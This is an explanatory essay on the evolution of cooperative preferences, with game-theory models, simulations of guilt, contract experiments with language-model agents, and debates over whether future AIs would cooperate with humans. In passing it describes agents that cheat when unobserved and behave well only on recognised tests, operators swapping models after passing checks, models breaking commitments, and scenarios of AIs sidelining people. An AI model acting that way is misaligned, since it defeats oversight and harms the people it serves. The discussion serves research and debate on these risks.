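Economists study such questions with a method that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In this method, agents inherit preferences instead of fixed behaviour. Each agent does whatever best satisfies its preferences, given what it knows about its partner, and its material payoff determines how many copies it leaves. An agent can therefore care about its partner's payoff even though only its own counts towards its fitness.

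Agents that visibly care about others can still be exploited. Suppose the players in the donation game move at the same time, and an agent gives its partner's payoff a weight of one half. It values donating at 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so it donates to everyone, and selfish partners receive 3 and give nothing back. An agent that cares only about partners who share its preferences does better. A few such agents among defectors earn 2 when they meet one another and 0 otherwise, while the defectors always earn 0.

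Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalised this in 2007 for agents that meet at random. Their results, as summarised in Wang and Wu's *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), show that when everyone can see everyone else's preferences, only efficient outcomes can survive. In the donation game, that means mutual cooperation. Newcomers can invade an inefficient population by recognising one another, cooperating among themselves and treating everyone else as the existing population does.

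When nobody can see preferences, self-interested behaviour wins. Partners can't respond to a concern they can't see, so they treat caring and calculating agents alike, and the calculating agent saves 1 on every donation it doesn't make. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo had reached a similar conclusion in 2001. Dekel and his co-authors found that their own conclusions also hold when preferences are almost completely visible or almost completely hidden. Most real cases probably lie between these extremes.

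Unpleasant preferences can also be an advantage when others can see them. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) mentions rival firms that each decide how much to produce. If the rivals know that a manager's contract rewards sales as well as profits, they expect that manager's firm to produce a lot, so they produce less. The firm then earns more profit than it would if the contract rewarded only profits. A reputation for aggression can thus work as a commitment too.

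### Partly moral agents

Alger and Weibull asked what happens when preferences are hidden but agents do not meet at random. They found that selection favours agents that maximise

(1 − k) · π(x, y) + k · π(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is an agent's material payoff when it does x and its partner does y, so π(x, x) is what it would get if both did x. The number k, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with k = 0 cares only about its own payoff, while one with k = 1 does whatever would be best if everyone did the same, which Alger and Weibull compare to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative.

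The evolutionarily stable k equals the degree of assortment, which in the running example is the relatedness r in Hamilton's rule. A rare newcomer that does x in a population where everyone else does y meets another newcomer with probability r and an established agent otherwise, so its average payoff is (1 − r) · π(x, y) + r · π(x, x). An agent with k = r maximises this same expression. Established agents with k = r are therefore already doing whatever would serve a newcomer best, so no newcomer can do better than they do.

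In the donation game, suppose the partner donates with probability y. An agent with degree of morality k values its two options at

- donating: (1 − k)(3y − 1) + 2k
- not donating: (1 − k) · 3y

Donating is better by 3k − 1 whatever the partner does, so the agent donates if k is above one third. Since the stable k equals r, cooperation evolves if r is above one third, which is the same condition as in Hamilton's rule. Moral preferences therefore don't make cooperation any easier to evolve here. Alger and Weibull's result concerns the motive that could produce cooperation.

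One of their examples suggests how much assortment there might be between unrelated people. In a class of 100 business students, a new course changes the ethics of 40, on average. After graduating, each student has a 50 percent chance of going into business with a classmate. A student with the new ethics then has a partner who shares them about 20 percent of the time, even if almost nobody outside the class does. In the running example, an agent with k = 0.2 would not donate.

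Such an agent behaves exactly like a selfish one in the donation game, so selection can't favour one over the other. Selection can act on smaller differences in k in games where agents choose how much to contribute, since a higher k then leads to a larger contribution. The result also depends on agents knowing how common each kind of behaviour is and choosing the best response to it.

Even a fully moral agent in this sense does not necessarily care about its partner. Suppose two agents have to divide a job into a leading role worth 2 and a supporting role worth 1, and neither earns anything if both choose the same role. In a population where everyone insists on leading, everyone earns 0. A selfish visitor would take the supporting role, as would an altruist, earning 1 and leaving its partner with 2. A visitor with k = 1 would choose a role at random, because that would be best if everyone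 did it. Its partner would get only 1 on average, so the locals would rather meet the selfish visitor.

The theory does not fit all human behaviour either. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that when payoffs are sums of money, these preferences depend only on monetary outcomes and can't explain several regularities in experiments. Language models often depart from them too. For example, Grok 4.20's cooperation changed greatly when researchers multiplied every payoff by the same number.

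Wang and Wu let agents choose their partners, which can lead similar agents to pair up even when preferences are hidden. In their model, purely selfish agents can lose because they get stuck in inefficient arrangements, and agents that care only about the total payoff can lose because they accept an unfair share of it. When preferences are hidden, the type that reliably does well gets satisfaction only from dealing with its own type, and then maximises their joint payoff. Such agents always have a reason to leave other partners and find one another. The model assumes that finding a new partner is effortless, and the concern that evolves is limited to the agent's own kind.

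### Reading another agent's program

Software can reveal its dispositions in ways that people can't. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The programs form a "program equilibrium" if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

In the donation game, a very short program can sustain cooperation between strangers who meet only once. It donates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise gives nothing. Two copies earn 2 each. A player who changes the program in any way, for example to accept the donation and give nothing, gets 0 from the original. The marker is the entire program, so an impostor can't copy it without also copying the cooperation. But the program also gives nothing to an equally cooperative one that differs by a single space,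 so later researchers designed programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate.

Such a program has no concern for anyone. A calculating developer could submit it for profit, because it provides the same commitment as a conscience in every situation the code covers. Readable code therefore makes cooperation easier but reduces the advantage of sincere concern.

Language models are harder to read than such programs, but others can examine a model's internal activity, ask how its developer trained it or test a copy. An employer cannot test copies of a job applicant. Suppose an agent cheats in one out of ten encounters when it thinks nobody will find out. Fifty disguised tests would have a 99.5 percent chance of catching it at least once. If the agent can recognise the tests, however, it may not cheat in any of them.

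The better such checks work, the more a developer can gain by defeating them, as in markets that reward apparent helpfulness. An operator could also pass the checks with one model or prompt and then switch to another, just as it could after earning a good reputation.

### Guilty agents in simulated populations

Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, tested whether guilt could survive selection. Their agents played ten-round donation games, with the same partner in every round. Guilt was only a penalty that an agent imposed on itself after defecting. Some agents responded to guilt by cooperating from then on, while others felt guilty and kept defecting. The remaining agents never felt guilt and either always cooperated or always defected.

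Agents with non-social guilt felt guilty after any defection, while those with social guilt felt guilty after defecting only if their partner felt guilty too. Finding out whether the partner felt guilty further reduced the payoff of agents with social guilt.

The table applies the model to the running example, with a guilt penalty of 1.5 and a deduction of 0.1 for observing the partner. Both kinds of guilty agent defect in the first round and cooperate once they have felt guilty. Each number is the payoff to the agent on the left over ten rounds.

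| | Partner never feels guilt and always defects | Partner has non-social guilt | Partner has social guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guilt-free defector** | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| **Non-social guilt** | −10.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| **Social guilt** | −1 | 16.4 | 16.4 |

Agents with non-social guilt lose heavily to defectors because they repent and then cooperate for nine rounds with a partner that never cooperates. Agents with social guilt lose only 1 unit of payoff, from checking their partner ten times. But once guilt-free defectors have gone, agents with non-social guilt can spread because they don't lose payoff by checking, and this lets the defectors return.

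In the running example, a social agent of this kind has the advantage over guilt-free defectors in a large, evenly divided population only if the guilt penalty plus 11 times the cost of observing is below 18. In the well-mixed simulations, social guilt spread only when the cost of observing was low, and it did best when the penalty was about as large as the cost of cooperating. If the penalty is smaller, agents can bear the guilt and keep defecting. If it is larger, agents that always cooperate gain on the guilty ones, and guilt-free defectors then exploit those unconditional cooperators. Non-social guilt did not evolve at all.

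Both forms of guilt did better when agents played and copied only their neighbours in a network. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 agents on a grid with four neighbours each. With a benefit of 2, a cost of 1 and a low observation cost, social guilt dominated for penalties from about 1 to 8. With a benefit of 4, agents that always cooperated and never felt guilt were often the most common. The researchers also used 1,000-agent networks in which a few agents had many connections. Non-social guilt became common in these networks with a benefit of 4, because guilty agents formed clusters that protected them from defectors.

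None of the six strategies could fake guilt. An agent that displayed guilt without giving up any payoff, then defected for the remaining nine rounds, would earn 27 from a partner with social guilt. Such agents would soon replace those whose guilt was real. In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock makes a similar point about chatbots, which lose almost nothing by saying sorry.

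The simulations also left out the most important rival, an agent that cooperates until the last round and then defects. They show that guilt can outcompete unconditional defection, but not whether it can outcompete well-calculated cooperation. The missing comparison matters because selection favours an emotion through the behaviour it causes, as the earlier guilt model *When It's Good to Feel Bad* explains.

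### Where contracts run out

Calculated cooperation is least reliable as a substitute for sincere concern when nobody has written down what an agent should do. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify the right action for every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this idea to the instructions and rewards that people give AI systems, which are also incomplete.

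Suppose a contract in the donation game punishes any agent that gives nothing. An agent can still choose between careful help, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and careless help, which leaves its own payoff unchanged and raises its partner's by 1. If no court can tell the two kinds of help apart, selfish agents give careless help and get 1 each, instead of the 2 each they would get if both gave careful help. An agent that values its partner's payoff more than half as much as its own will give careful help, because doing so lowers its own payoff by 1 but gives its partner 2 more than careless help would.

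*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, ICML 2026) proves a general version of this. The proof covers every rule that a designer could impose, including fines, bonuses and bans. A rule can respond only to differences that the contract can describe, so it treats some different situations as the same. The proof assumes that under every available rule, the best joint action in some situation is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one self-interested agent would gain by doing something else.

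In that situation, self-interested agents fall short of the best total payoff, and in every other situation they can at most reach it. Their average loss is therefore at least the probability of the least likely situation multiplied by the smallest possible shortfall. For example, if that probability is 5 percent and that shortfall is 2 units, the agents lose at least 0.1 units on average. Agents that give enough weight to the total payoff can sustain the best action even in situations the contract does not cover.

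The proof depends mostly on this assumption. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if contracts can cover everything, or if the designer can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that parties who can't describe future events may still be able to write an equally good contract about their payoffs, if they can forecast those payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Other economists doubt that people can do this.

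The experiments used five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In one set of experiments, pairs of agents played single prisoner's dilemmas in which each also chose a level of effort that no contract could mention. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest neither instruction. The table gives average scores, where 100 means the agents always reached the best joint outcome.

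| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Neither | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The bottom row is unsurprising because the agents did what the researchers told them to do. The top row supports the theory better. An enforced contract made selfish agents cooperate 82 percent of the time, but they often skimped on effort instead. Without a contract, one sentence in the prompt moved every model from near-perfect scores to zero, so a partner who knows a model's weights can predict little about its behaviour if the operator can write such a sentence.

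Huang and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to the total payoff without any instruction. In the running example, donating requires a weight above 0.5 because it lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the total by 2. The estimated weight was about 4 for GPT-4o and at or near zero for the other four models. Huang and colleagues conclude that most current models are not prosocial by default. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* likewise reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas.

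The middle row complicates that conclusion. These agents scored 9 without a contract and 89 with an agreement that nobody enforced. They seem to have kept their word when breaking it would have benefited them, as Frank's honest people do, although they may have treated the agreement as an instruction. In longer and more complicated contracts, however, *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that agents broke their commitments when it was convenient. Telling them not to do so made this less common, but often at a substantial loss.

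In a second experiment, agents fished from a shared pond for several months. Prosocial agents again did better than selfish ones, with or without contracts. Selfish agents tried to take more than an enforced limit in 28 percent of rounds. But when the pond regrew at a constant rate, a contract could in principle have specified the best catch, and the models often set the limit far too low. Some of the loss therefore came from badly written contracts rather than from limits on what a contract can express.

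### Good for the group, costly for the agent

Huang and colleagues also proved that in a strict social dilemma every agent earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. In the donation game, each agent earns 2 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect. But selection depends on how a caring agent does compared with a selfish one in the same population. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can cause a collapse and, if there are no other exploiters, can gain relative to everyone else.

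The contract that punishes agents for giving nothing does not change this. If a share x of agents give careful help and partners meet at random, the average payoffs are

- careful agents: 3x + (1 − x) − 1 = 2x
- careless agents: 3x + (1 − x) = 2x + 1

Careless agents have a payoff advantage of 1 in every population, just as defectors did without a contract. The contract raises everyone's payoff, but selection still works against concern for the partner.

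Customers could reverse this by paying more for agents that care. Careful help is worth 2 more to a customer than careless help and costs the agent 1 more, so an extra payment of 1.5 would benefit both. But the payment, like a developer's bonus for donating, favours careful agents only if customers can reliably tell them from careless ones.

Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's source code for prosociality before working together, and they call for ways to certify it. In workshop slides, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, including Huang, argue that well-aligned individual agents are not enough and that groups of agents need well-designed institutions. Certification is one institution that could make concern benefit the agent as well as the group. Without it, a firm that deploys a caring agent bears the cost of careful work but can charge no more than a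 firm whose agent is careless.

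## Whether cooperation would extend to humans

Certification, reputation and shared code can protect people only if people are among an agent's partners. Two companies' agents could inspect each other, trade for years and punish cheats without ever helping a human. Exact copies of an agent could be completely loyal to one another and indifferent to everyone else. Hendrycks fears that AIs would treat people as chimpanzees treat other troops.

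### Moral progress and the moral circle

The macroeconomist Scott Sumner is more hopeful in *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025), a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira at the blogging festival LessOnline. Sumner thinks agents tend to become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and he is cautiously optimistic that this will continue when AIs are smarter than people.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, replied in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025). He assumes that Sumner is extrapolating mainly from human history, and adds similar examples from biology, such as single cells joining to form multicellular organisms. But he thinks the forecast combines two claims. The first is that cooperators will dominate the world, in part because their ethical system is at least as advanced as ours. The second is that they will cooperate with humans.

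McCluskey thinks cooperators are at least 90 percent likely to dominate, but he is much less sure that they would cooperate with humans. This is partly because we can measure the results of cooperation fairly objectively, through national income and life expectancy, but we judge the growth of the moral circle (the set of beings whose interests people take into account) by our own current standards. History would look like progress by those standards even if each generation had only followed a fashion, just as hairstyles seem to improve steadily if you judge them all by this year's taste.

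Some of the change has not been expansion. McCluskey's example is that children have lost much of their freedom to wander during his lifetime. Adults now look after them rather like zoo animals, putting safety ahead of happiness, and he can easily imagine AIs treating people that way.

Sumner also argues that an AI with values of its own might be more ethical than one that shares its makers' values. An unaligned AI built by Nazis, for example, would empathise with Jews more than an AI aligned with Nazi values would. In *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025), McCluskey finds this partly right, but suspects it depends on contradictions within the Nazi moral system. A clever mind can notice that two of its principles conflict and give one up, but it would find no such conflict to correct if its values were consistent and simply left people out.

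According to McCluskey, Sumner's position implies that psychopaths cannot empathise because their thinking lacks something. McCluskey answers that they can empathise but usually don't unless it serves their goals. His source is an AI search engine's summary of expert opinion, which is weak evidence, but the distinction between understanding others and being moved by them doesn't depend on it. More recently, a participant in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* proposes that language models grasped what it means to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The same distinction applies here, because a model could grasp this and still not act on it.

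McCluskey thinks uncertainty about moral circles is probably enough to keep a sensible person's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe below 90 percent. He says that lowering the estimate to 50 percent requires examining which goals developers are likely to train into AIs.

### What people can offer in return

A one-sided version of the donation game shows when an AI gains by helping people. The AI can pay 1 to give a person 3, as before, but the person may have much less to give back. Let v be the value to the AI of whatever the person can return. The person returns it with probability p to an AI that has helped and with probability s to one that hasn't. Helping raises the AI's expected payoff if

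v(p − s) > c.

The benefit to the person, b, does not directly affect whether the AI gains by helping. An AI that gives up 1 unit to save someone's life gains no more than one that gives up 1 unit to hold a door open, unless the person's gratitude is worth more. If v is 3, the AI gains by helping only if p exceeds s by more than one third, so people still need to be able to tell helpful AIs from idle ones. If v is below 1, the AI never gains by helping, however well people can tell who helped.

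Staying in service can currently be very valuable to an AI, because people own most of the computers and control most of the copying. If staying in service is worth 100 units to a model and helping people uses up 1 unit, the model gains from helping whenever this raises its chance of staying in service by more than one percentage point. An AI that owned its own computers and could copy itself would lose most of this incentive to help people.

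People can also trade with AIs. Suppose a person does a job worth 3 to an AI in exchange for help that costs the AI 1, so the AI gains 2. If a machine can do the same job for 0.5, the AI gains 2.5 by using the machine instead. The person's work is then worth no more to the AI than the cheapest substitute costs, so v falls to 0.5. The person could ask for less and be hired again, but people need food, land and energy. Once a day's work earns less than a day's living costs, trade in labour can't support anyone who has no other income.

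People who own land or shares could live on those instead, provided the law protects their property. Suppose an AI would gain 1 by taking a person's property but would face a 10 percent chance of a fine of 20. The expected fine is 2, so the AI would leave the property alone, even if the owner had nothing to trade. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AIs to work mostly within existing institutions. He compares them to genetically engineered people, who would not necessarily overthrow the government because they were smarter than everyone else.

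AIs would have their own reasons to keep the law, since it could protect their contracts with one another. But a legal system can work well for those who run it and still exclude others. For example, the law has long protected farmers' ownership of chickens while giving the chickens themselves very little protection.

An AI that cares about people may help them even when it gets nothing back. If helping lowers its own payoff by 1, it has to value a person's payoff at more than a third of its own. If wealth or better technology reduces that loss to 0.01, a weight of 0.004 is enough, and selection against the AI becomes a hundred times weaker. A rich AI with a faint concern for people might therefore treat them well for a long time, but a poor one under heavy competition would not.

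### Horses, hens, cats and soybeans

Working animals are the clearest case of replaceability. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Their numbers fell because tractors and trucks had made their work cheap to replace, not because farmers had become crueller. Keeping a horse still cost at least the price of its hay, so its work could not be priced any lower.

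Hens have not been replaced. More than 20 billion chickens are alive today, so their partnership with humans is a great success by the biologist's measure of number of copies. But a hen lays eggs even in a cramped cage, so kindness earns the farmer little or nothing extra, and p − s is close to zero. McCluskey observes that people mostly know the ethical case against factory farming but respond mainly to its cost. His impression is that greater human intelligence has not made people treat cats and chickens more ethically, though greater wealth has weakly tended to.

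Cats fare better than hens because their owners like them, although most cats now do little useful work. McCluskey also thinks that people protect some animals partly to show others that they are cooperative. Being kind to a dog is a better signal than being kind to an octopus, because dogs can show gratitude and other people are more likely to notice. He sees no obvious reason why superintelligent AIs would use such signals. One possible reason is that an AI that breaks its word to a powerless person may later break it to other AIs. This would protect people only if other AIs regarded an AI's treatment of humans as a good predictor of how it treats its equals. People often don't make the equivalent judgement about each other, since few refuse to do business with someone because he eats chicken.

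Unlike livestock, people can shape the agents that might gain power over them. They choose what AIs learn from, test their behaviour and can still withdraw them. They can also make contracts, organise and go to court, so the comparison with livestock describes the present poorly. The comparison would fit better if people lost control of AI and had no property or legal rights that AIs respected. Even then, an AI trained on human writing might retain some liking for people, as cat owners like cats, although selection would not preserve that liking just because people needed it.

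In mutualism, two species benefit each other without either keeping the other. Soybean plants feed bacteria in their roots, and the bacteria supply them with nitrogen. In an experiment published in 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues prevented some of the bacteria from supplying nitrogen. Those bacteria reproduced less, apparently because the plant cut their oxygen supply. Neither species has to care about the other for this to work, as long as the plant controls something the bacteria need and responds to what they do.

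People who control computing power are in a similar position to the soybean plant. But AIs could help to build machines that generate their electricity and repair their hardware, whereas bacteria can't invent a replacement for soybeans. Mutualisms also develop over many generations, which gives each partner time to adapt to the other, but software can change much faster than people or their laws.

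### Millidge on a world of many AIs

Millidge, who in a December 2025 talk traced human values to harsh competition, hopes that competition between AIs could produce values people would recognise. He distinguishes "AI monotheism", in which one self-improving system takes all the power, from "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of AIs compete and none can dominate. Under monotheism, everything depends on whether the system's makers gave it good values. Millidge asks what would happen to values under polytheism.

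His main premise is that human values are not arbitrary. Friends help one another in trouble, curiosity leads animals to explore, and anger makes them punish cheats. Even envy has a use, he argues, because cooperation breaks down when one member becomes powerful enough to ignore the rest of the group. Many mammals have versions of these drives. Societies later turned them into more abstract values, such as justice and charity, which parents and schools could teach. If AIs face the same problems of cooperation, they may arrive at similar solutions.

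Millidge challenges the fear that competition destroys all values, which assumes that one ruthless type eventually replaces every other. He notes that plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight in much the same water, yet no single kind has taken over the ocean. He attributes this to frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. As a type spreads, its rivals gain more from learning to counter it. For example, suppose one kind of AI earns 3 when it is very rare and 0.04 less for each percentage point of its share of the population, while its rivals always earn 1. It spreads until it reaches 50 percent, where it also earns 1.

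However, frequency-dependent selection preserves variety, which can include parasites and cheats, like the calculating receivers who survived in the trust game. It also does not guarantee that any particular type survives; the ocean, for example, has thousands of species of plankton but has lost many others.

Millidge describes coalition politics as a similar process, in which the weak unite against whoever is taking over. An AI can be stronger than any other AI and still weaker than all the others together, so it has to cooperate to stay safe. A coalition also needs rules that its members can accept. He gives the example of liberalism, which let people with different beliefs work together, and notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

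If humans were much weaker than AIs, they would be valuable members of an AI coalition only while the rival coalitions were almost evenly matched. If two coalitions each have a strength of 50 and humans have a strength of 1, humans can decide which coalition wins, so both have reason to seek their support. If the coalitions have strengths of 60 and 40, humans can't change the outcome.

Millidge lists several conditions for values like ours to evolve:

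- Agents have roughly equal power.
- They can gain by trading.
- Cheating is possible, so that they need values to prevent it.
- They remember one another's conduct and can communicate.
- They can't work out the best action from scratch every time, so they need general rules such as "don't steal".

He is unsure whether AIs would meet them. Reading one another's minds might make cheating impossible, and AIs with enough computing power could calculate in each case whether betrayal would benefit them. They might still cooperate, perhaps far better than people do, because they could share their internal states directly, remember every past betrayal or even merge. But their cooperation need not involve anything like kindness.

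Several critics in the discussion of the talk thought Millidge expected too much convergence. One argued that evolution could have given a tool-using social animal instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another distinguished valuing friendship for its own sake from having learned that friendly behaviour is useful. People drop habits they learned for their usefulness as soon as those habits stop working. An AI that was friendly only because it was useful would likewise turn on its friends once it no longer benefited, even if it were not superintelligent.

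The most serious objection is that cooperation might not include humans. Human cooperation developed mostly among people of similar power, and one commenter pointed out that people's treatment of other species is not encouraging. Another expected fast, selfish replicators to exploit people's habit of cooperating, so that the interesting cooperation would begin only after humans were dead. A reply defending the talk concedes that cooperation may be a fairly large attractor, meaning an outcome reached from many different starting points, but that it "doesn't have to involve humans". This is essentially McCluskey's position. Roughly equal power is the condition that people are most likely to fail to meet, which makes the problem worse.

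Millidge suggests ways to include humans in cooperation among AIs. If developers align as many AIs as possible, even imperfectly and to somewhat different values, the well-disposed majority could unite against a few dangerous ones. He also wants people to connect their brains directly to computers so that they can take part in an AI society at its speed. But a faster connection would make people better partners only if they could contribute something that AIs lacked.

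### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

Whether humans returned an AI's help would matter less if the AI could not spread without its human partner. All complex cells descend from two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, that could originally multiply separately. Once they reproduced only together, selection favoured whatever helped the pair. The same would apply to a human and an AI that could leave descendants only as a pair. If the AI gave up 1 unit so that the human gained 3, the pair would gain 2, so generous pairs would spread even though the human and the AI share no genes or code.

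Biologists call such a merger an evolutionary transition in individuality. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argued that an outside rule could start one. He illustrated this with an experiment on red and green bacteria that differed only in a fluorescent marker. Researchers put mixtures of the two into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 communities and used each of the others to found two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mix, both colours survived, although neither had evolved to help the other.

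Rainey imagined a law under which every child receives an AI device loaded with what the parents' devices have learned, much as families already hand down phones and subscriptions. Pairs of humans and AIs would then vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, so selection could act on each pair as a unit. He expected people to become more dependent on their devices, and worried that governments or religious groups might alter what children inherited.

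The idea is coherent, but selection of this kind would be slow. Thirty-five rounds of selection took 70 days in the bacteria, but 35 human generations take about 900 years. An AI company can replace the model on everyone's device overnight, which would break the inheritance from parent to child. Selection would also favour pairs for having more children, not for being happier. A device that nudged its user into a large family and an unhappy marriage could outcompete one that gave her good advice.

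In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, of the University of Montpellier, proposed a version that needs no such law. Their introduction, which Bownds (2025) reprinted in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, describes an AI spread throughout society that does not replicate but persists because it is good at coordinating human networks. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see, including AI's influence on people's choice of partner, careers and access to education. They envisage a future in which humans would provide energy and reproduction while AI handled information. Hochberg does not consider this necessarily threatening, because in many earlier transitions the parts also lost some autonomy and more stable forms of life resulted.

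Rainey developed the theory in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). "Autogenic" means that a lineage produces the new component itself, as people produced AI, and later absorbs it into its own reproduction. He now distinguishes three routes and acknowledges that an AI that only persists would not by itself make humans and AI a full evolutionary individual.

| Route | What reproduces | What would favour care for people |
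|---|---|---|
| A lasting AI system that coordinates society | Humans only | The system's need for human users |
| AI lineages that form partnerships with humans | Humans and AIs, at first separately | Sanctions and choice of partner |
| AI that children inherit from their parents | The human–AI pair | A shared reproductive fate |

The last column is an inference from Rainey's account, which concerns individuality, not kindness. He says that separately evolving AI lineages could develop conflicting interests, so partnerships with them would need policing, sanctions or partner choice, like the soybean's. Selection would most strongly favour keeping the human alive and fertile when the AI is inherited, but even then it would not favour respecting what the human wants.

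Rainey's most realistic example is a business, because selection among businesses does not have to wait for human generations. Firms compete but seldom reproduce. If a firm's routines, knowledge and decision-making were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system to a new place, where it would recruit people and create a similar firm. Markets would then select among combinations of business and AI. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines. The firm would have reason to look after its staff only as far as this helped it to spread, and staff who were easy to replace would get little protection.

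Having created AI also does not guarantee people a leading role. The bacterium that joined the first complex cell became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could likewise become essential but subordinate. The cell depends on its mitochondria and keeps them supplied, which is cooperation by any biological definition, but few people would want to be in the mitochondrion's position.

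The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey is setting out the conditions for such a transition, not predicting one. Shi's *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026) adds that a human–AI combination could have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to count as a single mind. The people in it might therefore keep their own minds and wishes, and a firm of this kind could multiply for generations while everyone who worked there was miserable.
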